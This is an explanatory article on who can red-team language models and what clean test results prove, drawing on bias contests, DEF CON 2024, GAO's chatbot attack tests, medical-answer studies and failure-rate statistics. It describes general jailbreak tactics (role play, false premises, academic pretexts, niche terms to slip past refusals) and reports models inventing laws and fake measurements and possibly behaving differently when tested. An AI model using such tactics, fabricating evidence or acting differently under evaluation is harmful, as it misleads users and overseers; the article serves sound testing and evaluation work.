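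The reproduced entries fell into eight groups: gender; race, ethnicity and religion; age; disability; language; history; culture; and politics. Some were familiar stereotypes, such as assuming that an engineer is a man. Others were more debatable. The researchers counted a model's advice that students with high grades should choose science or engineering as a cultural bias, but a careers adviser might consider it sensible.

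From the interviews, Guo and colleagues also identified seven strategies for finding bias. They found four of these in expert work too: giving the model a role, making it choose in an imagined situation, feeding it false information, and claiming an academic purpose. They classed the other three as distinctive of non-experts: asking about a subject the tester knew well, raising controversial topics, and looking for groups that the training data probably under-represented.

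That contrast is weaker than it sounds because the researchers compared the contestants with published descriptions of expert methods, not with experts in the same contest. Their "non-experts" lacked technical expertise in AI, but the nine interviewees included students of cybersecurity and computer science and a person with a master's degree in religious studies. The researchers acknowledge that many participants brought knowledge of their own fields. The contest is therefore good evidence that people outside AI research can find repeatable bias, but the participants all came from one university and many were well educated.

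The first Singapore challenge, in 2024, included an online phase closer to ordinary use. IMDA first invited experts in culture, languages and AI from nine Asian countries to test four models for stereotypes about social groups in their countries. The experts produced more than 1,000 successful prompts. Then, over 12 days in December, more than 300 people from seven of those countries tried online to elicit the same kinds of stereotype. The count of 1,000 covers only the experts' prompts, so it doesn't measure how well the online participants did.

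### From single bad answers to documented flaws

DEF CON, a hacking convention in Las Vegas, held public tests of generative AI in 2023 and 2024. In 2024, the organisers wanted more than single jailbreaks. The winner of the grand prize for best single submission, who worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), described the event on the centre's website.

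According to the CSET account, participants tested OLMo, a model from the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, together with a second model that enforced OLMo's safeguards. They also received OLMo's *model card*, a document describing a model's strengths and weaknesses. According to the card, for example, the model would refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about members of minority groups. One offensive reply would not contradict that claim, because it allows for some failures. A participant had to show that the model failed more often than the card indicated, or in a way the card did not cover.

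The winner began with a conventional jailbreak, which earned a small bounty after the judges asked for improvements. On the second day, the organisers added a harder level that required testers to show a substantial flaw statistically, using hundreds of samples. After talking to an organiser, the winner realised that the target was the model card.

The model card did not specify whether the model was suitable for legal advice. The winner, who did not rely on legal training, first tried to get the model to agree with common misunderstandings of the law. This worked well, but the winner had to read each reply closely. Replies to questions about nonexistent laws were easier to score, because any summary of such a law had to be invented. In one case the model supplied a bill number and described the bill's purpose.

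Non-specialists can test a product by asking questions whose correct answers they already know. For example, an office worker who can't judge an answer about employment law can still ask the staff chatbot about a company policy that doesn't exist. This only tests whether the chatbot makes things up, so a lawyer would still need to check its answers about real law.

The winner's first legal report covered eight prompts, and the winner wrote 12 more after the judges asked for 20 in total. The report led to a new warning in the model card that the model might accidentally give professional advice and was no substitute for a qualified person. The model could still invent a law, but developers who read the card would know not to build a legal adviser on it without further work.

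The winner credits this success partly to a general understanding of how language models behave and which failures cause harm. An ordinary visitor might not have thought to check the card's claims, and even the winner needed the organisers' help to do it. The CSET account is one successful participant's story, so it can't show how most people fared. It does show how much the judges' feedback can improve a finding. The winner had eight prompts and a good idea, and an explanation of what was missing helped turn them into a documented flaw.

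### Harmful information from ordinary accounts

In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) tested whether four popular chatbots would give a malicious person useful help. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all produced information that could help someone plan and carry out an attack, each in less than 12 hours. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) notes that the companies did not know about the tests. GAO published its report that November without the prompts or the most dangerous details.

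The investigators used undercover identities. The commercial blogger Brinsa (2026) writes in *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* that these were meant to look like ordinary people with limited knowledge of AI. The identities show what the companies would have seen, but not how much the investigators knew. Brinsa adds that the investigators had prepared test prompts from NIST, the research organisation MITRE and academic studies. This material is open to anyone, but most users would never read it. GAO's summary does not describe the investigators' training, and GAO cautions that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

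The investigators should not count as non-specialists on this evidence. Their test shows what a determined person could get through an ordinary account, which is alarming, but not that someone with no preparation would get the same information as quickly.

GAO checked the information through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, who helped it decide which parts it could safely verify. This was a stricter test than counting any forbidden-sounding reply as a success, because a confident answer can be useless in practice. According to Brinsa, GAO acknowledged that time and safety prevented it from checking every step. It found that the information was good enough to act on, but did not find that a plan would necessarily succeed.

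In its online summary, GAO says that the information was not new but that the chatbots assembled it within hours instead of weeks or months. A patient person could have found the same facts elsewhere, which matters when judging how much danger the chatbots add. The summary gives no timed comparison with someone using a search engine, so how much time the chatbots saved is GAO's judgement.

The companies' own figures are based on individual replies, and a rate per reply can look reassuring even when the user has what he needs by the end of the conversation. One company reviewed more than 300 of GAO's prompts and said that about a third had led to harmless answers, a third to refusals and a third to something less harmful. According to FedScoop, GAO's Kevin Walsh described this review to an interviewer and remarked that it was almost a display of the safeguards working. But the investigators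 still got what they wanted. Brinsa cites a letter in which OpenAI judged that three of 325 ChatGPT responses, less than 1%, fell short of its current policy.

Walsh also said the results show that these products are "not fully in the control" of the companies that run them. That seems fair for the versions GAO tested, since every company had safeguards against this kind of help and every product gave it anyway. However, GAO tested each product only once, on one of two randomly assigned subjects, and didn't disclose which result belonged to which company. Customers therefore can't use the report to determine which chatbot is safest or how often a similar attempt would succeed. Anthropic disputed the comparison between the models, and all four companies told GAO that their products had improved since the spring, which only a new test could confirm.

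### What ordinary users contribute

Ordinary users can test an application with knowledge that a specialist would have to learn, even if they know nothing about AI. Language is the clearest example. IMDA reports that Singaporean testers had less success with formal Malay prompts translated directly from English than with everyday Malay. A security team that ran its English test set through translation software would probably get formal prompts. IMDA gives no counts for the two styles, so this is the testers' impression, but it fits with common sense about how people write to a chatbot.

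In Japanese, by contrast, one tester found that a very formal request, in the style of official documentation, revealed a secret that the equivalent English request had not. Vietnamese testers finished their easy challenges within 30 minutes, but when they tried Vietnamese prompts on applications in other languages, such as Malay, they did not get comparable results. A trick that works in one language may not work in another. IMDA recommends rewriting test prompts in each language's conversational style, including its indirect and polite forms, and involving native speakers in designing the tests and reviewing the answers.

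Lived experience helps people notice what is missing from an answer. One Bias-a-thon participant thought that stories about gay people would be scarce in a model's training data and asked ChatGPT for ten love stories. None was about a gay couple. A reviewer who read only one of the stories might well have found nothing wrong. The participant noticed the omission because they knew who might be left out and asked for enough stories to check.

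Another participant in Guo and colleagues' study asked for pictures of academics at a conference. The pictures included both women and men, with more men when the conference was about computer science. When the participant asked for academics winning awards, the pictures showed only men. Someone making a slide for a talk might type requests like these.

People who use a product also ask about their own lives and include details that a tester may not think of. A lawyer testing the staff chatbot might ask how long parental leave lasts. A father whose baby has arrived six weeks early might ask whether he can start his leave today and take the rest when the baby comes home from hospital. His question depends on two policies and leaves out the official terms that a document search may need. Such everyday requests can expose more problems than a planned attack, as with NIST's television guide,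 which looked worst in ordinary use.

The chatbots in Weedon and colleagues' workshop consistently refused openly harmful requests, but they did worse when a tester mentioned a personal difficulty before asking for something normally harmless. One chatbot, for example, produced a detailed meal plan of under 1,000 calories a day, which could encourage an eating disorder. A filter that checked only the request for a meal plan might not flag it, but a person who has lived with an eating disorder would probably recognise the danger at once.

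Ordinary users plausibly find failures that specialists overlook, but none of these exercises tested this directly. A direct test would require giving both groups the same application, the same amount of time and the same definition of failure, and comparing what each found.

Organisers also need to be able to use what testers know. According to CSET, on the second day of DEF CON's 2024 event the organisers required submissions to be in English because the judges had difficulty grading samples in languages such as Japanese and Korean. The rule made scoring more reliable, but a participant who found a flaw that appeared only in Korean could no longer submit it.

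## What testers without specialist knowledge miss

A tester has to trigger a failure, recognise it, and work out its cause and severity. An office worker can trigger one with an ordinary question, such as asking the staff chatbot whether the company can dismiss her while she is on sick leave. If the answer is wrong, she will probably believe it unless she knows employment law. Even if she doubts it, she can't tell from the chat whether the model made it up or the document search found an old policy.

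The public exercises showed that people without security training can make applications fail, but they have more difficulty recognising a failure in a specialised subject. Tracing a failure's cause often takes access to the product's internals as well as skill.

### Bringing about a failure

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022) describes one of the first large tests of what ordinary people try when attacking a language model. Anthropic had 324 US crowdworkers, people who do small online tasks for money, try to make its research models behave badly. They wrote nearly 40,000 prompts. After each turn, the worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one. At the end of the conversation, the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. The workers considered roughly 35% of their attacks successful.

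That rate is a poor guide to today's products, but what the workers didn't try is still instructive. The models were trained partly on computer code, yet the researchers saw no attacks on their ability to write programs. Anthropic's own staff, testing informally, also found that they could attack the model by asking it to play a malevolent character, a method missing from the published collection.

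Ganguli and colleagues think that more domain experts might have tried attacks involving code, which their workers didn't try. The instructions may explain this equally well. The researchers asked workers to get the model to say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things", which suggests insults more than software. They could have mentioned code, but kept the instructions open to encourage creativity. They also didn't know what expertise the workers had, so the lack of these attacks can't show that people who don't program never think of them.

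Subject knowledge can help a tester get past safeguards. In October 2023, the Royal Society (the UK's national science academy) and Humane Intelligence asked 40 postgraduates in health and climate science to get Meta's Llama 2 model to produce false or misleading science. The postgraduates had no training in writing hostile prompts. The society's *Red teaming large language models (LLMs) for resilience to scientific disinformation* reports that they submitted more than 260 of the model's replies in two hours, most containing apparent misinformation.

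Llama 2 generally refused to repeat well-known falsehoods about COVID-19 and climate change. Some students got round this by replacing a familiar term with a niche technical one that someone outside the field would not have known. The event had no comparison group of non-scientists, so it can't show how many fewer failures they would have produced.

### Recognising a wrong answer

Testers can trigger many failures without specialist vocabulary. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), Draelos, Afreen and colleagues asked four public chatbots the same 222 questions, of the kind people type into a search engine, such as how to get rid of a headache or treat a baby with a high fever. The researchers used the chatbots' ordinary web pages, almost entirely in the last four months of 2024, and added no instructions. Fifteen licensed doctors judged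 the 888 answers without knowing which chatbot had written them.

The doctors found problems in 21.6% of Claude's answers and 43.2% of those from Meta's Llama, with the other two chatbots in between. They judged 5% of Claude's answers unsafe, and 13% of the answers from both GPT-4o and Llama. Their instructions gave examples of what to look for:

| Problem | Example |
|---|---|
| Unsafe advice | Recommending salty broth during an illness, when the patient might be a week-old baby |
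| False or outdated content | Suggesting sleeping pills as the first treatment for insomnia |
| Missing information | Not telling a parent that a baby under three months with a fever above 38°C needs emergency care |
| Missing question | Advising on "period bleeding" without asking whether the patient has been through menopause |
| Poor writing | Putting a critical warning at the end of a very long answer |

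A careful reader with no medical training might notice the buried warning. The missing advice about a baby's fever is much harder to spot because nothing in the answer looks wrong. A parent would notice the omission only if they already knew the advice.

The rates are for products that the companies have since replaced. Only one doctor judged each question, and an acceptable answer had to be as good as one a board-certified specialist would write. The study had no lay raters, so it doesn't measure how many of these problems a patient would have caught.

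Tone can make an error harder to notice. At the Royal Society's event, Llama 2 told one student that there was "no such thing" as long COVID, and told another that hydrogen is not explosive under normal conditions. Both students knew the answers were wrong. The organisers suggest that the model's scholarly, authoritative style could hide inaccuracies, particularly from non-experts. That is plausible, but everyone at the event was studying a relevant science, so the organisers did not test it on non-experts.

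### Why lay users and an LLM judge can agree and both be wrong

In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) tested whether an LLM judge can supply the knowledge that a team without experts lacks in dietetics and mental health. They wrote 25 requests for each field and had GPT-4o and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo answer each one. Ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists chose the better answer in each pair for their own field. Ten lay users per field also compared the answers, as did GPT-4, the LLM judge.

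| Agreement on which answer was better | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Lay users with the judge | 80% | 80% |
| Experts with the judge | 64% | 60% |
| Experts with each other | 75% | 72% |

The paper's abstract reports that the experts agreed with the judge 68% and 64% of the time. Those figures come from a second version of the test, in which the researchers told the judge to act as an expert. That instruction lowered the judge's agreement with lay users to 76%. Two people choosing by coin toss would agree about half the time, so all the expert figures are fairly low.

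Even 80% agreement between a company's testers and its judge would not show that both are reliable, because they could share a preference that has nothing to do with accuracy. In this study, the judge often treated a more detailed answer as a clearer one, while the experts wanted simple language and only as much detail as a client could use. If lay users are also impressed by detail, they will tend to agree with the judge even when the more detailed answer gives worse advice.

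The judge also missed harm that the experts noticed. One psychologist objected strongly to an answer that gave the user a probable diagnosis based on a couple of vague symptoms. Szymanski and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that the judge resembles lay users because developers train models largely on lay people's ratings.

The researchers compared lay users and experts with the judge but not with each other, so the published figures allow for a wide range of agreement between the two groups. In dietetics, lay users differed from the judge on 20% of choices and experts on 36%. If experts also differed from the judge on every choice in the lay users' 20%, the two groups disagreed with each other on 16% of choices and agreed on 84%. If the two groups never differed from the judge on the same choice, they disagreed on 56% and agreed on 44%.

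The experts' lower agreement with the judge does not prove that the judge was wrong, because the experts disagreed with one another on about a quarter of the choices and there was no independent answer key. Choosing the better of two answers is also different from spotting a dangerous one, because both answers might be safe or both harmful.

The study was also small. Every figure for agreement with the judge is a multiple of 4%, which suggests that the researchers counted each of the 25 questions once per group. If so, the gap between lay users and experts is only four questions in dietetics and five in mental health.

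Models have improved much since then, but nobody seems to have published the same three-way comparison with models from 2025 or 2026. The closest study, *CQA-Eval* (2025), used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to judge long answers to clinical questions. When given the same instructions as the human raters, the judge could agree with experts on correctness and relevance at least as well as the experts agreed with each other. The 60% figure is therefore not a fixed limit on LLM judges. *CQA-Eval* still recommends them only as a supplement when experts are scarce, not as a replacement. It compared the judge only with experts, so it doesn't show whether lay testers would now do better.

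### What experts and lay users look for

Experts and lay users also start with different ideas of what a good answer contains. Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, asked people to write rules for scoring a model's answers about nutrition and teaching mathematics. Each field had five experts and five lay users; the lay users had previously worked with a dietitian or a tutor. Participants wrote rules after reading each request, then revised or added to them after seeing three answers. Five language models did the same task.

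The counts for nutrition show some of the differences. Each cell gives the average number of rules per person or model, before and after seeing the answers:

| Subject of the rule | Experts | Lay users | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dietary information | 5.0, then 4.2 | 5.4, then 2.4 | 10.0, then 6.4 |
| Safety of the diet | 1.2, then 2.0 | 0, then 0 | 1.2, then 0.2 |
| Asking the user follow-up questions | 2.6, then 0.6 | 0, then 0.4 | 0, then 0 |
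| Layout | 0, then 1.4 | 1.8, then 1.6 | 0.4, then 0.2 |

Lay users began with as many rules about dietary information as the experts did, but none of them wrote a rule about whether a diet was safe. Before seeing the chatbot's answers, none of them required it to ask the user anything. The doctors in Draelos and colleagues' study treated a missing question as a fault in itself.

For a request about breakfast cereal, one dietitian set a maximum for added sugar and minimums for fibre and protein, while a lay user wanted the answer to list every ingredient and all the nutrition facts. A tester using the lay user's rule could confirm that the answer included this information, but not that the cereal suited the person asking. In another case, an answer about weight loss recommended diets that a dietitian considered potentially harmful. She added a rule against these diets, which the language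 models did not flag.

Some of the lay users' rules would improve a product. One was that a maths tutor should guide the student to the right answer before pointing out the error, and another was that it should leave the rest of the problem for the student to finish. The language models' rules mostly repeated what was in the request or the answers. With only five people per group, the exact averages could easily change if the study were repeated. The researchers did not test whether the experts' rules catch more failures in use, although it would be surprising if rules that never mention safety caught as many unsafe diets.

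### Tests staffed by clinicians

If recognition is the main difficulty, one solution is to recruit testers who know the subject. The Pentagon tried this in a pilot run by Humane Intelligence and announced its completion in January 2025. DefenseScoop (2025) reports that more than 200 people took part, including clinicians and healthcare analysts from the military health system. They tested three language models on summarising clinical notes and on giving medical advice as a chatbot.

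According to Nextgov's *DOD announces completion of pilot to identify medical AI vulnerabilities* (2025), the exercise identified more than 800 "potential vulnerabilities and biases". We can't tell from this total how many were confirmed problems or how many could have hurt a patient, so it is about as hard to interpret as the 139 failures from the unpublished NIST exercise. The findings may be more useful as material for later tests, which is how the department planned to use them, according to Fox, in *DoD to develop scalable genAI testing datasets*. The pilot also shows that a crowdsourced test doesn't have to rely on lay people.

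Clinicians can check the test questions as well as the model's answers. For *SafeMed-R1* (2026), a project to make a medical model safer, researchers wrote about 10,000 hostile questions in Chinese, such as requests for prescriptions that the model should not give. Over two months, 160 doctors from 14 specialties reviewed test tasks. When the model failed an item five times, the researchers sent the item to an expert panel, where at least two licensed clinicians assessed it separately. If the clinicians could not agree, the researchers rewrote or removed the item.

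This is a sensible precaution because a model can fail an item repeatedly when the item itself is wrong or ambiguous, and a lay tester would probably blame the model. But removing disputed items may also remove the questions where patients most need a careful answer. "Physician" also covers a wide range of experience, and 47% of the reviewers were in their first or second year of residency, the training doctors do after medical school.

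*A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation* (2026) cites earlier work in which clinician-supervised teams found safety errors and critical errors that standard tests had missed. It describes most medical red-teaming as fragmented, limited to a single area or based on few hostile prompts. Its own test cases are short written scenarios, and the researchers assess the text of the replies. These tests would not reveal a faulty login, because no reply depends on who is using the chatbot.

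### Tracing the cause

Suppose a tester asks the staff chatbot what a colleague earns, and it gives a figure. The tester has brought about a failure and recognised it without any special training. But the same reply could have several causes, each needing a different repair:

| Possible cause | Evidence that would confirm it |
|---|---|
| The model invented the figure | The colleague's payroll record |
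| Too many people have access to the original file | The permissions in the company's file store |
| The search uses a copy that lost the file's restrictions | The copy's permissions, and a log of the passages the search retrieved |
| The payroll tool runs under a manager's account | The tool's settings |

Testers can't tell from the chat window alone whether a personal detail in a model's reply is real or invented. Anthropic's crowdworkers made 916 attacks that sought personal information, and Ganguli and colleagues found that some of the addresses the model gave were neither real nor accurate. Other details, such as social security numbers, were difficult to check. A tester who reported every detail as a leak would have raised some false alarms, but one who assumed the model had invented them all might have missed a real leak.

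Other weaknesses, such as an outdated component, a password in the source code or a leak through network traffic, may leave no sign in the conversation, however long a tester chats with the product. Finding them takes access to code, settings or traffic, and usually someone who can interpret what they find there.

A security specialist with only the chat window could not identify the cause either. But a non-specialist can narrow it down if the team gives her more to work with. She could ask about the salary from two test accounts with different permissions. If only the payroll manager's account gets the figure, the restrictions may be working properly. She could also compare the figure with an invented salary that the team had planted in the test files. Someone who knows the system has to do some preparation, but the checks take little skill to carry out.

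Even specialists with full access may be unable to explain why a model produced a harmful reply. Bullwinkel and colleagues contrast this with ordinary security flaws, which testers can usually reproduce, explain and rank by severity. Testers may also not know how often a prompt will draw out harmful content, or which other prompts would have the same effect. Expertise therefore helps more with a faulty permission, which someone can find and correct, than with a fault inside the model.

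### Judging how serious it is

Some of Anthropic's crowdworkers asked the model how to make bombs or illegal drugs. A detailed reply may be dangerous or nonsense. Ganguli and colleagues point out that judging how harmful the replies are requires enough knowledge of weapons or chemistry, and they weren't sure the workers had it. GAO needed experts for the same reason when it checked the chatbots' answers to its investigators.

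People also disagree about failures they can judge without knowing chemistry. Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers rate the success of each of 1,000 attacks, then compared their ratings with the original attacker's. They measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The score was 0.32 on the five-point scale and 0.49 when they reduced the ratings to success or failure. It reached its highest value, 0.55, when they also left out the attacker's ratings. The researchers had deliberately not defined "harmful", so a written definition would probably have raised these scores.

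AI specialists struggle to judge how serious a harm is too. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people with computer science backgrounds who build or reuse sets of red-teaming prompts. One, working abroad, struggled to decide whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law there differed from the law in his home country. Two found it hard to say whether reproducing song lyrics on request breaks copyright. Another observed that "jailbreaks aren't always as harmful as they seem", since the instructions a model gives may be inaccurate or fictional.

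A lawyer or a chemist could have helped with several of these questions. None of the 22 people had worked with experts outside computer science on red-teaming language models, though a few had done so on other projects. One of them said that only professionals can assess whether an answer about making poison gas is accurate.

The sample limits how far these findings apply. Fifteen of the 22 participants were doctoral students and only three worked in industry, and the researchers recruited them through public collections of prompts. Industry teams may work differently. Microsoft's red team, for instance, has called in subject experts on several operations. But Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found that people who reuse a collection of prompts often adopt its definitions of harm too. A company that downloads a popular collection may therefore be relying on a computer science student's view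 of copyright law or medicine.

### Aids for non-specialists

Organisations that cannot staff a whole test with specialists can give other testers prompt templates, training or scoring guides, and have experts review a sample of the results. Each measure helps with a different part of testing.

*Prompt templates* mainly help people bring about failures. A list of topics might have reminded Anthropic's crowdworkers to ask for code. Templates can also lead to a lot of repetition. Some of the workers, who were paid for each set of five conversations, devised a fill-in-the-blank request for insults and changed only the group and the first letter. This let them make many attacks with little thought about whether any were useful. One of Alvarado Garcia and colleagues' interviewees similarly complained that many of the harmful requests in a popular set of prompts were rewordings of the same one.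 A template works better if it describes a situation and lets testers fill in details from their own lives.

Training can teach people how to press a chatbot that refuses a request. The Royal Society's organisers recommend it for future events, so that scientists can combine their subject knowledge with skill in writing manipulative prompts. Their untrained students did better when playing profiteers or propagandists than when playing well-meaning people, and felt more able to generate harmful misinformation by the end. But the organisers measured confidence and did not compare trained testers with untrained ones. A short course in prompting also won't give testers medical knowledge, such as when a baby's fever is an emergency.

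*Scoring guides* written by experts address recognition more directly. If a guide requires any answer about fever to mention babies under three months, an office worker can check for the warning without medical training. In the study of scoring rules, once experts, lay users and models had seen the answers, they all began to write rules around what the answers contained. The researchers therefore recommend involving experts before anyone sees an answer, and again afterwards if the budget allows.

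A guide, like a benchmark, covers only the errors its writers thought of. Draelos and colleagues make this criticism of HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark, which penalises unsafe advice only if clinicians have listed it as unsafe for that particular question. They note that there are "essentially limitless ways to give bad medical advice". A more detailed guide does not always help. In *CQA-Eval*, finer-grained instructions did not consistently bring the LLM judge closer to the experts. They could help with correctness on a three-point scale, but broader instructions worked better for relevance. Lay testers might respond differently from an LLM.

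Guides can also be badly written. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on continually training advanced models, advises teams working with domain experts to screen a draft guide against a checklist before anyone uses it, because the same weaknesses recur in guides across fields. It also warns that if the experts' labels are inconsistent, a team cannot rely on them to validate an LLM judge, however well designed the judge is. Having a second expert score some of the same answers would reveal the inconsistency.

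Expert review of a sample can show what non-specialist testers missed, provided the sample includes answers they accepted. Suppose, using invented numbers, that non-specialists check 1,000 of the staff chatbot's answers about employment law and flag 100 as wrong. A lawyer reads those 100 and confirms that 60 are wrong. This removes 40 false alarms but doesn't show how many of the 900 accepted answers are wrong. She then reads 90 of the 900, chosen at random, and finds nine wrong. That suggests about 90 errors among the 900, so the testers caught roughly 60 out of 150. A team could make the same calculation with its own results, and the lawyer would read 190 answers instead of 1,000.

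Ganguli and colleagues suggest another way to use experts sparingly, by letting testers mark replies they don't feel qualified to judge. This would work well for bomb-making instructions, because most people know they can't judge the chemistry. It would work less well for a confident statement that long COVID does not exist, because a tester who believed it would have no reason to mark it.

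## What it means when a test finds nothing

Suppose a team asks the staff chatbot 50 different questions about parental leave, a payroll clerk checks every answer, and all 50 are right. The result makes it very unlikely that the chatbot gets a third of such questions wrong. But a chatbot that got one in 50 wrong would still pass the same test more than a third of the time.

### How much a clean result rules out

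If a failure occurs with probability *p* in each trial, a single trial is clean with probability 1 − *p*. If the trials are independent, so that one result does not change the chance of failure in the next, all *n* trials are clean with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of seeing the failure at least once is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

A failure that occurs once in 1,000 conversations has about a 5% chance (1 − 0.999^50) of appearing in 50 trials. The team would need about 3,000 trials for a 95% chance of seeing it. Yet in a product with 100,000 conversations a day, the same failure would occur about 100 times a day.

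The formula also gives an upper bound on the failure rate after a clean test. The bound is usually set at the rate that would give a clean result only 5% of the time, found by solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for small *p* this 95% upper bound is about 3/*n*, a result known as the *rule of three*. After 50 trials without a failure, the bound is about 6%.

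Doctors have used the rule for decades. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. The paper gives the rule for samples of more than 30 patients.

The 6% figure is an upper bound, not an estimate, so it should not be used to predict 6,000 wrong answers a day from 100,000 conversations. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) warns that such bounds can mislead when people reuse them in later calculations, and recommends taking account of whatever else they know. For example, if the team has confirmed that the chatbot's search holds only the current leave policy, it has some reason to expect a rate well below 6%.

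The next table shows how often a test would find nothing even though the failure exists. The figures for 520 trials or more come from Kaur's *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), and those for 50 trials follow from the same formula.

| True failure rate | 50 trials | 520 trials | 2,100 trials | 10,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 60.5% | 0.5% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
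| 1 in 1,000 | 95.1% | 59.4% | 12.2% | Under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |

Kaur, a researcher at APIsec Research Labs, uses figures like these to argue that clean results are informative, provided the failure would be fairly common. Suppose the failure rate is either 1% or 0.5%. A clean result in 520 trials is about 14 times as likely at the lower rate, which is substantial evidence for that rate. If the choice is between 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result is only 1.3 times as likely at the lower rate, so it barely helps to distinguish them.

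Kaur also calculates that, at a rate of 1%, a clean result in 520 trials is stronger evidence than a single observed failure. This is true only in a narrow sense, because testers would expect about five failures at that rate, so seeing just one would also suggest that the true rate is lower. A company still can't offset a known salary leak with a long run of clean trials. As Kaur notes, a reproducible failure shows what a system is capable of, but a clean result can't show that the system is incapable of failing.

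The number of clean trials needed depends partly on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur considers a regulator who thinks that releasing an unsafe system is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and who starts out thinking safe and unsafe equally likely. The regulator needs 915 clean trials to tell a failure rate of 1% from one of 0.5%, and 92,097 to tell 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 20,000. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) cites engineering work from 1993 that reached a similar conclusion about how many trials it takes to demonstrate a very small probability of failure.

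### Why the true bound is usually weaker

The rule of three assumes the trials are independent random draws from the conversations people will have with the product. Red-teamers choose their prompts deliberately, often to be difficult, so a clean result puts an upper limit on the failure rate for prompts like theirs, but not necessarily for other people's. Fifty correct answers to English questions about parental leave put no limit on the error rate for questions in Spanish or about sick pay.

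Kaur compared two popular sets of hostile test prompts with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. On one measure of text similarity, the test prompts scored 0.18 with one another but only 0.057 with the real queries. The real queries came from ordinary use and the test sets imitate misuse, so some difference is expected. Kaur had no large collection of real attacks, so the comparison doesn't show how well the test prompts represent them.

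A product that survives hostile prompts may often cope easily with everyday ones, but NIST's television guide did worse in ordinary use than under red-teaming. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) suggests building test sets from past usage or from small trial releases. For the staff chatbot, the team could draw questions at random from last month's logs. The bound would then apply to next month's questions too, as long as employees kept asking the same kinds of questions, but the team would still learn little from it about how the chatbot would handle a determined attacker.

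Trials can also resemble one another. If a team writes five questions and rewords each one ten times, the 50 results are not independent, because a chatbot that handles one wording correctly will probably handle other wordings of the same question correctly too. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of trials in each group and *ρ* measures how strongly results within a group are correlated. With groups of ten and a modest *ρ* of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so the 50 trials provide about as much evidence as 26 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 6% to roughly 11%. Kaur treats this correction as an approximation, but any positive correlation makes a clean result less informative.

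Microsoft's 50 pictures per prompt could show how the image generator handled that prompt, but not how it would handle a different one. Running many prompts only a few times each can miss failures within each prompt. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) tested four models on the same 90 safety and security prompts, first three times each and then 100 times each, with the models' randomness setting at zero. For every model, fewer prompts were free of failures after 100 runs than after three. Some drop was likely, because more runs give a model more chances to fail, but the short test alone would not have revealed those failures. A prompt that fails once in 50 runs, on average, will pass a three-run test 94% of the time.

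Broadwater estimated how many failures to expect by multiplying the failure rate in the longer test by the number of requests. One small model, Gemma 3N, would give about 5,400 harmful replies per 100,000 requests. That figure applies to requests like those in the test, which ordinary users would presumably make far less often.

Counting trials is harder when a person probes by hand. If a tester sends 100 messages, choosing each one in response to the last reply, Kaur counts them as one trial because they depend on one another. The rule of three doesn't help with a single trial, but one clean attempt by a skilled tester can still be good evidence. Kaur gives an invented example of a procedure that produces a failure 90% of the time with an unsafe system and 10% of the time with an acceptable one. If it finds nothing, that result is nine times as likely with the acceptable system as with the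 unsafe one. A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean trials to provide as much evidence about a failure rate of one in 1,000.

Nobody can assume that a real team is that good. Kaur recommends trying the procedure on a system known to have the problem, which researchers call a *positive control*. For the staff chatbot, the control could be a test copy with a known leak. If the testers don't find that leak, their clean result on the real product means little.

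Testers may also see a failure and not recognise it. In the invented example about employment law, the non-specialists caught only 40% of the errors. If the people checking 50 answers also catch only 40% and report no errors, the 6% bound applies only to errors they would notice. The bound on all errors is about 15%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises medical researchers to ask how thorough a study's detection methods were whenever it reports no harmful events.

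Finally, the result applies only to the version the team tested, and any later change can introduce a new failure. Kaur adds that a model may behave differently if it detects a test, which would make a clean result less informative even if the product hasn't changed.

### A flaw that expert reviewers missed

The GDELT Project, which analyses news coverage from around the world, describes a case in which experts appear to have read too much into a test that found no problems. Its post, *GenAI, Disinformation & The Critical Importance Of Applied Real World LLM Red Teaming*, is undated, but its post number falls between those of GDELT posts from 12 February and 26 June 2024, so it probably dates from the first half of that year.

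In a test, GDELT asked a leading model that could interpret images whether various pictures were deepfakes (realistic fakes made with AI). The model labeled real images of certain politicians as fake and deepfakes of others as authentic. It also claimed to have run detection software and gave invented measurements to support its verdicts.

When GDELT reported the problem, the company treated it as urgent. GDELT and the company were both surprised to learn that academics, consultants and election specialists had already red-teamed this scenario at length and concluded that it could never happen. GDELT's most basic tests had found it in less than 60 seconds. According to the post, the experts' reports showed that none of them had tried the question with different politicians and topics. They had assumed that a narrow set of prompts represented the model's behaviour on the whole subject.

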